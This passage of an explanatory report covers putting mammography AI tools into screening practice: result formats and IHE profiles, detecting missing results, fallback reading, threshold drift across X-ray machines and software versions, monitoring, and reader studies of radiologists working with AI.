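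Readers had little chance of noticing from their screens that examinations were not reaching Mia, because its output appeared only after it flagged an examination. An examination Mia never received looked the same as one it had classified as normal. Comparing the daily number of examinations with the number of AI results would reveal a gap of this size almost immediately.

### The form in which the result comes back

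An AI tool can return its findings as data, as a layer of graphics, or as a finished picture.

| Format | What arrives | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured report | A list of findings with their type, position and often a score | Show or hide marks on the original image; pass findings to reporting software |
| Overlay | Graphics stored separately from the picture underneath | Usually show or hide the graphics, but other software can't interpret them as findings |
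| Secondary capture | A new picture with the marks burned into it | Look at it beside the original, but not remove the marks |

With a structured report, the viewer draws the marks. American Health Imaging's *Opening an MG CAD Structured Report* describes a viewer in which the radiologist can point at a mark to see the type of finding and the name and version of the software. The radiologist can hide the mark but can't move or edit it. A secondary capture is easier for a developer to produce, since almost any viewer can display a picture, but according to Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics*, the radiologist then has to transfer results by hand. A hospital may have little choice between the two, because PACS viewers vary in their support for structured results. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that some still depend on secondary captures or on overlays that work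 only with one company's products.

IHE publishes profiles, which specify how products should use standards such as DICOM for a particular job. Its *AI Results (AIR)* profile (2022) defines a limited set of building blocks, including findings, measurements, locations and outlined regions. Every viewer that follows the profile must be able to display them, so a hospital doesn't need new display software for each algorithm. The profile leaves out secondary captures because other software can't use their contents. Mammography's older structured report remains in a separate profile, so a viewer may handle mammography marks well without supporting AIR, or the reverse.

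A second profile, AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I), covers running the tool. One system requests an analysis, another assigns it, and the tool's server reports when it has finished. The image viewer Weasis uses this method to show whether a task is queued, running or complete, so a reader can tell a late result from a missing one.

Neither profile is final. According to February 2026 notes from IHE's radiology committee, 13 vendors had tested AIR since 2022, but the committee kept AIW-I at the trial stage with the comment "Need more experience". A hospital buying an AI tool can ask for both, but it will probably find better support for exchanging results than for tracking tasks.

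### Putting the mark in the right place

If the tool has analysed the "for processing" image and the radiologist is looking at the "for presentation" one, the viewing software has to match the two images and check whether their coordinates agree. Each presentation image should contain a reference to its source and a field recording whether positions stayed the same when the machine converted it. DICOM (2024) recommends showing the tool's marks if the field is "yes" and withholding them if it is "no". If the field is missing, the software can compare the orientation and pixel spacing of the two images and adjust the coordinates before showing the marks.

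If the connection between the tool and the imaging system goes wrong, a mark may appear mirrored or shifted. A radiologist would quickly notice a mark in the black background, but might dismiss one two centimetres from a tumour as a false alarm. Comparing both views of the breast and checking the labels on the image against those in the report can help catch these errors.

Image-viewing software can show the wrong image or patient details even without AI. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge (Cedara) Mammo* (2014) concerns 28 units of a mammography viewer that could display an image other than the one the reader had selected. Another correction, in January 2026, concerned a version of GE HealthCare's Centricity viewer that could, in certain workflows, show patient details that did not match the images, according to beudamed, a website that collects such notices.

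Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI results fail in these ways. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 screening examinations. Only one study reported technical errors, and only one reported marks in the wrong location.

### Why "no mark" and "not analysed" must look different

If a mammogram has no marks, the tool may have found nothing, failed, or never run. The DICOM report for mammography has separate codes for these cases. FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health data, also lists these codes.

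| What happened | What the structured report records | What the reader's screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| The whole analysis ran and found nothing | All algorithms succeeded; without findings | Analysed, no findings |
| Part of the analysis failed and the rest found nothing | Not all algorithms succeeded; without findings | Incomplete analysis |
| The whole analysis failed | No algorithms succeeded; without findings | Analysis failed |
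| The software did not attempt the analysis | Not attempted | Not analysed |
| The images or the result got lost | No report exists | No result received |

The last case is the hardest to display because the viewer receives no message. It has to be set up to check for a result for every screening examination and to show a warning when none has arrived.

The difference between a missing result and a low score matters because readers find cancer in about one in 5,000 women with low scores (in MASAI), compared with about one in 200 screened women overall. A reader who mistakes a missing result for a low score would underestimate the chance of finding cancer about 25-fold, and might look less carefully.

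Some viewers already distinguish between an analysis that found nothing and one that failed. Intelerad's *Displaying CAD Marks on Mammography Images* describes a summary that shows the number of marks on the current image and in the whole examination, and stays on the screen even when the tool has found none. The viewer in American Health Imaging's instructions also shows whether the analysis succeeded.

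Under IHE's newer AIR profile, a tool should record a negative finding as a result, but a failed or unattempted analysis belongs in the workflow record. A viewer that reads only the results would therefore show nothing if the analysis failed or was never attempted. Systems don't usually keep workflow records for long after a task ends, so a hospital investigating an interval cancer two years later might be unable to tell whether the tool had run unless it had stored that information separately.

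### The worklist and the final report

With triage, the score also has to change the worklist, the queue readers take their cases from. If the score is late, the examination should stay in the queue for two readers, because sending it to a single reader would treat the missing score as a low score.

At the time of the London deployment, the NHS's screening software could not accept AI results automatically. It also required a reason for each recall, which Google's tool didn't supply. Eight of the nine services that the researchers interviewed used paper worksheets to show which reading step came next for each case. Staff valued the paper as a final check that each woman would get the correct result, but an AI tool can't read a worksheet or move it to another pile. A service that wants automatic triage would have to replace the paper and find another way to check results.

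After reading the mammogram, the radiologist decides which AI findings, if any, belong in the final report. But doctors elsewhere in the hospital may see the stored AI result without knowing that the radiologist rejected it. *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a recent IHE profile, covers this step. In the intended sequence, the radiologist assesses the AI findings while reading, and the hospital then distributes the signed-off AI results with the report (Kämmerer, 2025). IHE's committee still considers the profile too new to move beyond trial use. Until products support it, departments need their own rule about who can see unreviewed results and how long to keep them.

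### When the tool is down

An examination without a valid AI result should get the reading it would have had before the department introduced AI. If AI normally acts as the second reader, a person does the second reading. If AI normally triages examinations, two people read the examination, even where the tool would have closed it by itself for a low score. A radiologist who uses AI only for marks can read without them. If AI is an extra reader, the human readers' decision stands, and the department can run the tool later and review any new flags.

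The department also has to decide how long to wait for the AI to come back before asking people to do its readings. In London, the first reading usually came two days after the X-ray, so staff could have waited out a short interruption. For a longer one, they would need spare readers. Aberdeen screened about 550 women a week during GEMINI. If AI had been the second reader, each week without it would have meant about 550 more human readings, or 11 hours of work at 50 an hour. A service could manage this if it still had trained second readers with time to spare, but not if it had already cut their posts or moved them to other work.

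A total breakdown is easy to notice. In a partial failure like GEMINI's, most results still arrive and everything seems normal, so someone should be responsible for the daily count and have the authority to switch to the fallback. Before sending out normal results, staff should also check that every woman has had the required number of readings. (A tool can also keep returning results while its accuracy changes, which a count will not reveal.)

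### Data protection and the time it takes to install a tool

Mammograms are health data, so sending them to an outside company requires a legal basis, a contract and security checks. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how five NHS hospitals went through this process. They were installing a tool that detects spinal fractures on CT scans, but the setup was much the same as for mammograms: a local server, forwarding rules in the PACS and an encrypted connection to the cloud.

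| Hospital | Months to data-protection approval | Further months to first scan analysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| D | 13 | Withdrew | – |
| E | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Quick approval did little to speed up the whole project. Hospitals B and E gave approval within six months but then spent a year or more on the technical work, delayed by coordination with outside suppliers, shortages of IT staff and limits on what the hospitals could do themselves. All five hospitals required an assessment of the risks to patients' data, but they disagreed about the rest of the paperwork, and one asked for nine forms. Each had only one data protection contact, often with no cover for holidays or sickness. Hospital D spent 12 months discussing whether the project was research or ordinary care, then raised questions about liability and purchasing, and withdrew.

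The supplier removed identifying details from scans before they were sent to the cloud, encrypted the data in transit and in storage, and allowed connections only from approved network addresses. It also kept audit logs, which a hospital needs to find out who has opened a woman's images and can also use to check whether an AI result arrived before the reader made a decision.

The viewer needs protection as well as the AI server. Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, reports a flaw in some versions of the Centricity viewer that could expose users' login details on the workstation. Someone who obtained them might be able to alter data or make the system unavailable, and either could affect an AI result before it reaches the radiologist.

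### One company's viewer or a shared platform

A hospital can avoid some of the display problems by using the AI company's own viewer, which is designed to show the AI's marks and scores. But readers then depend on that viewer for everything else too, and Vara's viewer in the German PRAIM study lacked a zoom function. If the AI viewer runs alongside the PACS instead, readers may have to log in to a second program. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* warns that they may then use it inconsistently.

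A shared platform lets a hospital run AI tools from several companies through a single connection. NHS England is building one for research, called AIR-SP, with nearly £6 million of public money, according to the government's announcement, *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*. National Health Executive reports that 90% of AI tools in NHS screening have not moved beyond pilot projects because each hospital trust has to set up its own systems. TechRound reports that the government expects the platform to save £2–3 million on each multi-site study. If that estimate is right, the platform would recover its cost after two or three such studies. Its first study is a breast screening trial whose description matches EDITH.

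A fault in a shared platform can affect every centre that uses it. GEMINI's timeout affected one region, but a similar fault in a national system could leave dozens of centres without AI results on the same morning, and they would all need their second readers back at once.

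## How is a tool fitted to local women and machines, and kept accurate?

An AI tool that did well in published studies may rank mammograms less accurately at another hospital. It may also rank them just as well but flag far too many or too few women, because its scores run higher or lower on the local machines.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone, covering 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.890, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.858 to 0.915 showing the uncertainty in that average. The 95% prediction interval, 0.731 to 0.960, is more useful to a hospital about to install a tool, because it estimates where the result of one new study would probably fall. A tool at the upper end would score a woman with cancer above one without it 96 times out of 100, and a tool at the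 lower end 73 times.

The interval is wide mainly because AUC varies between studies. Ciurescu and colleagues calculated it on the logit scale (the natural logarithm of AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)), where the average is 2.09 and the standard deviation between studies is 0.48. The prediction interval, which also accounts for uncertainty in the average, is 2.09 ± 1.09, or an AUC of 0.731 to 0.960. Even if thousands more studies made the average almost exact, the interval would still run from about 0.76 to 0.95.

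A hospital that has already chosen a product faces less uncertainty than this, because the 14 studies tested different tools and counted different cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.949 for one version of Transpara when they counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.908 when they added interval cancers. Neither the year of publication nor the use of samples with extra cancers explained the spread between the 14 studies. European studies averaged 0.928, North American ones 0.906 and the rest 0.840, but the products tested and the way screening programmes have mammograms read also differed between regions.

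### Differences between women

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies the ways a new site's data can differ from the training data. The women may be different, cancer may be more or less common, or the machines may produce different images, and several of these can change at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes models that did worse at a second American hospital, where the patients were younger, more of them were Black and a smaller share of the masses were cancerous.

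Age matters partly because younger women more often have dense breasts. In a Canadian study reviewed by Ciurescu and colleagues, accuracy fell as density rose, but only seven of the review's 26 studies gave results by density. The share of women attending for the first time matters too. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's tool recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader. Among returning women, the tool recalled more than the readers, who had earlier images to compare.

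If cancer is twice as common at one site as at another, the share of flagged women who have it will be nearly twice as high, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both. A programme that invites women every three years will usually find more cancers at each visit than one that invites them every two, because the cancers have had longer to develop.

There is little evidence on how well AI performs across ethnic groups. Derek Nguyen of Duke University says in Healthcare in Europe that few demographically diverse databases exist for training AI, and that the FDA does not require diverse data for validation. None of the 26 studies in the 2026 review had planned in advance to report results by ethnicity.

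Makita, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG on 338 patients at a university hospital in Tokyo. Of their 676 breasts, 127 had cancer. The AUC was 0.897 (95% confidence interval 0.860 to 0.934), and at the usual cut-off of 10 the tool had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 90%. Excluding ten cancers that were not visible on the mammograms raised the AUC to 0.930. In a small additional test, 13 doctors read 40 of the cases, and their average AUC barely changed, from 0.750 without the tool's output to 0.756 with it.

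This suggests that the tool works on Japanese women, but the study can't show how well it would work in Japanese screening. Nearly one breast in five had cancer, far more than in screening. The normal cases were easier than usual because the researchers chose only women with clearly normal mammograms in both 2019 and 2021. The mammograms of the 95 women with benign lesions were probably harder to read than usual. GE machines took at least two-thirds of the mammograms, so the study provides little evidence about other makes.

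### Differences between machines

Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* that mammography machines differ in their detectors and image-processing software. Of the four makes compared in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Hologic's images emphasise sharp features the most and Siemens's emphasise soft features the most.

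Such differences affect radiologists and AI differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers 28,278 American mammograms, read by radiologists and by a combination of research models. When X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the models' specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the radiologists' did not change noticeably. Firmer compression of the breast slightly lowered the radiologists' specificity but not the models'. The AI may therefore be less accurate than usual on an image whose quality looks fine to a radiologist.

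Switching to a newer X-ray machine, even one from the same maker, can change how many women a tool recalls. Google's tool recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those X-rayed on its successor. Results can also shift on synthetic mammograms, which a computer derives from tomosynthesis. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a test in which a tool made for ordinary mammograms had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on synthetic ones, and they advise against using such tools on synthetic mammograms without tuning.

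In Aberdeen, the team that later ran GEMINI tested Mia on 55,916 past examinations. Mia ranked them well by likelihood of cancer, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the supplier's standard threshold it would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the readers had recalled. The supplier had trained Mia on images from several makers' machines but had never evaluated it on the model of Hologic machine used in Aberdeen.

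The supplier then used 16,204 of the examinations to set a local threshold. When the team applied it month by month, Mia's recall rate jumped on four machines, at a different date on each. The team found from information stored with the images that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software. Mia flagged between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it, while the first reader's recall rate hardly changed. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's rate fell to 13.0%. It then flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the test examinations, compared with 261 for the first reader alone.

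### How a shift in scores changes the number of flags

A small shift in scores can have a large effect because many healthy women score just below the threshold. Suppose a tool flags 10% of women without cancer and 80% of those with it, and the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. A software upgrade then raises every score by half a standard deviation. The table shows what happens to the earlier example's 10,000 women, 68 of whom have cancer, if nobody moves the threshold. The last row shows an equal downward shift.

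| Scores | Women without cancer flagged | Women with cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 993 (10%) | 54 (80%) |
| Half a standard deviation higher | About 2,160 (22%) | 62 (91%) |
| Half a standard deviation lower | About 370 (4%) | 43 (63%) |

The AUC is the same in all three rows because every woman keeps her place in the ranking. Moving the threshold by half a standard deviation would restore the results in the first row. If scores shifted upward, readers would soon complain about twice as many flags. A downward shift is more dangerous because the department might take fewer flags and less work as signs that the tool had improved, while it missed 11 more cancers.

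Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound on 22,673 past mammograms from three types of machine in one Swiss screening programme. The threshold with the best combined sensitivity and specificity was 23 out of 100 for the whole programme, but each type of machine had a different best threshold.

| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own best threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
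|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

If a centre replaced its Philips machine with the Siemens one and kept the threshold at 23, the number of flags per 10,000 women would rise from about 500 to 2,350. If the tool were acting as second reader and all 1,850 extra flags went to arbitration, they would add 9,250 readings, counting each arbitration as five. That is almost as many as the 10,000 readings saved by replacing the second reader.

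Separate thresholds cut the overall share of flagged women from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more cancers. But on the Philips machine, the tool still flagged only 27 of 35 cancers, while the human readers had recalled 33. Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool was trained on too few images from this type of machine, and suggest that a programme might have to stop using AI on such a machine. They also warn that radiologists who read images from several machines could misunderstand the scores, because a score of 16 would be too low to flag on the Siemens machine but high enough on the Philips one.

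### Fitting the tool, step by step

1. Collect past examinations with known outcomes from every machine in use. They should be consecutive, so that the share of cancers is realistic, and old enough for interval cancers to have appeared, which in Britain takes three years. Local records can be incomplete. In the study of Google's tool, the researchers had to add known interval cancers until each service matched its nationally reported rate.
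2. Run the tool unchanged, at the supplier's threshold, without giving the supplier the outcomes. In Aberdeen, the company ran Mia in a secure environment, and independent researchers matched the scores to the diagnoses.
3. Compare the distribution of scores between machines, between software versions and with the supplier's reference data. This step doesn't need outcomes, so it can include images taken last week.
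4. Decide how many flags the readers can handle, choose a threshold that produces about that many, and test it on examinations that played no part in the choice. Two of nine studies that Ciurescu and colleagues compared chose the best-looking threshold and reported its performance on the same data, which makes a tool look better than it is.
5. Check the results by age, breast density, ethnicity, first or repeat screening, and machine.
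6. Run the tool silently on current examinations, so that it produces scores but no reader sees them. If it flags too many or too few women, reset the threshold and start this step again.
7. Go live once the flag rate has settled within the target, and keep enough readers to return to ordinary reading if it moves.

The silent run matters because the examinations with the most complete outcomes are also the oldest. In the London deployment of Google's tool, the researchers set the first thresholds using images from around 2016. When they ran the tool silently in the winter of 2023–24, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers attributed the change to newer machines, a different mix of cases and readers who now recalled fewer healthy women.

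They had decided that the tool should recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader and cause less than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. After about two weeks, they raised the thresholds. At the first service, the tool then recalled 6.7% of women and the first reader 4.7%, just within the two-point limit. At the second, the tool still recalled 10.0% and the first reader 4.7%, so the tool would have needed another adjustment before being put into use.

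### How few cancers a local test contains

If a hospital tests a tool on 10,000 women, 68 of whom have cancer, and the tool flags 54 of the 68, the measured sensitivity is 79%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 87%, so the hospital can't tell whether the tool misses about one cancer in eight or one in three. If the tool flags 10% of all the women, the interval for the flag rate is much narrower, from 9.4% to 10.6%. A hospital can therefore set a threshold for a chosen flag rate quite accurately, but can only roughly estimate the share of cancers the tool catches at that threshold.

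To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital would need about 250 cancers (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 246), which means screening about 36,000 women. A centre of Aberdeen's size screens that many in about 15 months and then has to wait up to three years for the interval cancers. To measure sensitivity as precisely in a group that makes up a tenth of its women, it would need more than 12 years of examinations. The researchers who tested Google's tool put the requirement lower, at 150–200 cancers for each group, but few single centres could meet that either.

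In a study of nearly 116,000 women, researchers found no systematic disadvantage for any group by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. However, the tool failed their test for women of mixed ethnicity, because its sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's and the confidence interval extended to 16 points below. This group had only 21 cancers, so a single cancer accounted for the whole difference. The researchers also excluded women who did not return for a later screen, some of whom may belong to groups that screening already serves badly.

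Hospitals can get more reliable answers by pooling their data, as long as they record the machine, software version and threshold for each examination. Otherwise, a difference between two groups of women might only reflect the machines at their clinics.

### Moving a threshold, recalibrating scores and retraining

There are three ways to correct a tool that doesn't suit a site.

| Correction | What changes | What it can fix | Who can normally do it |
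|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | The cut-off, but not the scores | Too many or too few flags | The hospital, within the settings the approved product allows |
| Recalibrating the scores | The conversion of the network's output into a score, but not the ranking | The same, and scores that mean different things on different machines | The manufacturer, or a function built into the approved product |
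| Retraining | The network itself, including how it ranks women | Cancers that the tool ranks too low on some machines or in some women | The manufacturer |

Even moving a threshold often involves the supplier. Mia comes with six preset operating points, which the supplier validates on local data before the tool goes live. The Aberdeen team thought many centres would lack the data or technical knowledge to adjust thresholds themselves.

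In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a plan asking the FDA to authorise future changes to a tool in advance. The FDA's advice on these plans is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a plan must describe each change, how the company will test it, and its benefits and risks. A plan can include adjustments for a single site. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan needs one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so it doesn't entitle a hospital to retrain the tool.

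Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes a device already on the market in a way that could affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital can choose a threshold that the supplier's instructions allow, but it would normally take on those obligations if it retrained the network. Ciurescu and colleagues add that the regulation and the EU's AI Act class these tools as high-risk and require monitoring after they go on sale.

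*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to recalibrate scores automatically, without knowing which women have cancer. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the maker of Mia. Their program ranks recent scores from the new machine and replaces each with the score at the same rank in a reference set. For example, a score higher than 90% of those from the new machine becomes the score higher than 90% of those in the reference set.

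They tested this correction on a research model whose threshold they had set for Hologic images. On images from an IMS Giotto machine, sensitivity and specificity were badly out of balance. The correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) from 0.30 to 0.65. On Siemens and GE images, the index barely changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. It needed only about 250 examinations from the new machine, which many centres collect within days. In simulations, it also kept the balance steady when a centre gradually replaced a machine or a software update sharpened the images.

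Unlike a new threshold, this method keeps the meaning of a score roughly the same on every machine, which helps readers who see the scores. But it assumes that cancer is about as common as before and that the tool still ranks women as well as it did before. On the Swiss programme's Philips machine, it could have produced a normal flag rate while the tool still ranked too many cancers low. If cancer became more common after a long break in screening, the method would wrongly lower the scores to correct for the rise. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that someone can look for the cause, and they say the method does not replace regular audits.

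### GEMINI's old thresholds

Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before GEMINI began, but de Vries and colleagues could not do so because of time constraints and governance rules. They instead reused thresholds derived from the earlier Aberdeen data. Mia then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study, a difference equivalent to about 170 of the 10,889 women in the evaluation.

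This difference is too large to be explained by chance differences in which women attended, but its cause is unclear. The machines' software may have changed again before the study started. Natural variation is also possible, since Mia's monthly rate had varied by several points in the earlier study even without an upgrade. GEMINI also used a newer version of Mia. The old thresholds worked fairly well this time, but one upgrade had already tripled the flag rate on the same machines. De Vries and colleagues therefore paused changes to the machines until the study was over, which a routine service couldn't do for years.

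### What to monitor after installation

Hospitals often rely on user complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm to discover that an AI tool has gone wrong, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. These methods are slow and miss problems that nobody notices. A department can instead check a few numbers every week: how many examinations the tool rejected, the median score, the share of women flagged, and the recall and arbitration rates. It should check scores and flags separately for each machine and software version, because averaging across machines can hide a jump on one of them.

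Weekly figures vary by chance, so small changes take longer to detect than large ones. A centre that screens 550 women a week and normally flags 10% of them would expect 55 flags, but chance alone would usually produce anywhere from 41 to 69. A threefold jump would be obvious in the first week, while a rise from 13.0% to 14.6%, as in GEMINI, would take about six weeks to detect reliably. Ciurescu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on limits for these rates and on what staff will do when a rate crosses one.

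The number of cancers found varies far too much by chance to be checked weekly. The same centre would find two or three in an average week, but none in about one week in 16. Over a year it would find about 143, give or take 23, so even then it could easily overlook a 10% fall.

Staff need two or three years of follow-up to count the interval cancers, and so to learn how many cancers the readers and the tool together missed. They can then look up the tool's score for each woman who had an interval cancer and check whether the missed cancers come mostly from one machine or one group of women. Differences between small groups may take longer to appear.

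Programmes that let AI close normal cases without a human reading need another way to find what it misses. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays AI has called normal. In mammography, this would reveal poor images or a serious fault, but few missed cancers. MASAI found about one cancer in 5,000 low-scoring examinations, and at that rate radiologists would have to read thousands to find one.

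### What to do when the software or the machine changes

A new version of an AI tool can improve the average result and still do worse for some women. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all taken on one model of Siemens machine.

| Examinations given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
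| Cancers found at screening | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Readers' false alarms | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 47 more of the cancers found at screening, with only slightly more top scores overall. The number of interval cancers with the top score hardly changed, because 23 moved up to it and 24 moved down from it. Eleven cancers found at screening also lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. The last row shows that the new version would more often have agreed with radiologists when they were about to recall a healthy woman, which matters if they see the scores.

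Ciurescu and colleagues propose that each programme keep a fixed set of its own past examinations with confirmed outcomes, and run every new version on it before use. Staff can compare the flag rates, review each cancer whose score has dropped below the threshold, and choose a new threshold if necessary. Running the new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks would then show whether the result holds for current images. Staff need to update the set periodically as the women and machines change.

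Ciurescu and colleagues would also use the fixed set after a change of mammography equipment, but its images come from the old equipment, so they can't show how the AI will score images from the new equipment. A hospital that kept the raw measurements could run new image-processing software on old examinations, but Hickman and colleagues note that the NHS does not routinely store these measurements because of the cost. De Vries and colleagues suggest X-raying realistic model breasts. Transpara's scores for one artificial mass varied widely at unchanged settings, so staff would have to repeat the X-ray many times before and after the upgrade.

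The department therefore also needs new examinations of real women, and results from Roschewitz and colleagues suggest that a few hundred are enough to reveal a shift in scores. Until it has them, it can run the AI on the changed machine without showing radiologists its results, while they read those women's mammograms as usual.

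## Do radiologists read better with AI in controlled tests?

An AI tool can rank local mammograms accurately and still be of little use if radiologists don't make better decisions with it. To test whether they do, researchers usually run a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists judge the same past mammograms twice, with and without the AI's output. Because the readers and cases are the same both times, skilled readers or easy images can't favour one condition.

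### How the test works

Radiologists who read the same mammograms twice, once with AI and once without, may do better the second time because they remember some of the images. *Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography* (2020) shows the usual remedy. In the first session, 14 radiologists read half of 240 mammograms with AI and the other half without it. After a break to let them forget the images (the washout period), they read the first half without AI and the second half with it, so memory should have helped both kinds of reading about equally.

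For each examination, the reader typically decides whether to recall the woman and rates how suspicious the images look. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give the AUC. With 75 women who have cancer and 75 who don't, there are 5,625 ways to pair a woman who has cancer with one who doesn't. A reader's AUC is the share of these pairs in which the reader gave the woman with cancer the higher suspicion rating, with ties counting as half.

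The margin of error has to allow for variation among readers and among cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 Dutch radiologists read the mammograms of 75 women with cancer, giving 900 readings with AI and 900 without. Without AI, they recalled the woman in 735 readings, or 81.7%. These readings aren't independent, because a faint tumour is hard for all 12 readers to see, and a reader's level of caution affects all 75 of their readings. The researchers treated both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 89%. Treating the 900 readings as independent would give a narrower interval, from 79% to 84%.

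Lewis, Wells and colleagues compared 35 Australian readers with a research model on 30 examinations showing specks of calcium (*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, 2026). The model flagged eight of the ten cancers, and the readers caught 63% on average. The reported P value of 0.043 comes from a test that allows for differences among readers but not among cases. With only ten cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. The researchers also chose the model's threshold on the same 30 cases, which inflates its measured performance, and they describe their findings as exploratory.

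### Why half the women have cancer

Test sets contain a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening because a realistic set would be too large to read. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports a detection rate of 0.72% in Dutch screening. At that rate, a set with 75 detected cancers would need about 10,400 women, and 12 radiologists reading every exam twice would do 250,000 readings. The actual set had 75 cancers among 150 women, so they did 3,600 readings.

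Researchers can still calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUC from a test set enriched with cancers, but the PPV from that set does not apply to screening. Enrichment can also change how radiologists read, because those who expect many cancers may recall patients more readily.

### An early test of Transpara

In 2019, the journal *Radiology* published a test of an early version of Transpara. In a crossover design, fourteen American radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer, with and without AI in sessions at least four weeks apart. Their average AUC was 0.87 without AI and 0.89 with it. With AI, they caught 86% of the cancers instead of 83%, and their specificity was 79% instead of 77%. Reading time was 146 seconds without AI and 149 with it.

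These gains are small, but readings of some individual cases changed a great deal. Four of the 14 radiologists recalled a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer when reading without AI, and 11 did when using it. Manisha Bahl, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, was most struck that the tool alone did as well as the average radiologist, according to Health Imaging's *AI may help radiologists interpret screening mammography without added reading time*.

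### The Dutch eye-tracking test

Gommers and colleagues tested a newer version, Transpara 2.1.0, on screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The tool showed its risk category (low, intermediate, medium-high or very high) as soon as a reader opened an examination, but showed its marks and region scores only if the reader clicked a button. Readers had no earlier images. A camera below the screen tracked where they looked.

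| Average across readers | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | Under 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Share of breast area looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

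(The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect.)

The average reader ranked about seven in every 100 pairs of women wrongly without AI and about three with it. The change in recall decisions was less certain because readers moved in different directions. One radiologist's sensitivity rose from 76% to 91% while their specificity fell from 99% to 83%. Another's specificity rose from 76% to 95% while their sensitivity fell from 88% to 85%. Sensitivity also varied less between readers with AI, ranging from 80% to 93%, compared with 65% to 91% without it. Some of that narrowing would happen by chance, since readers with extreme results in one session tend to have less extreme ones in the next.

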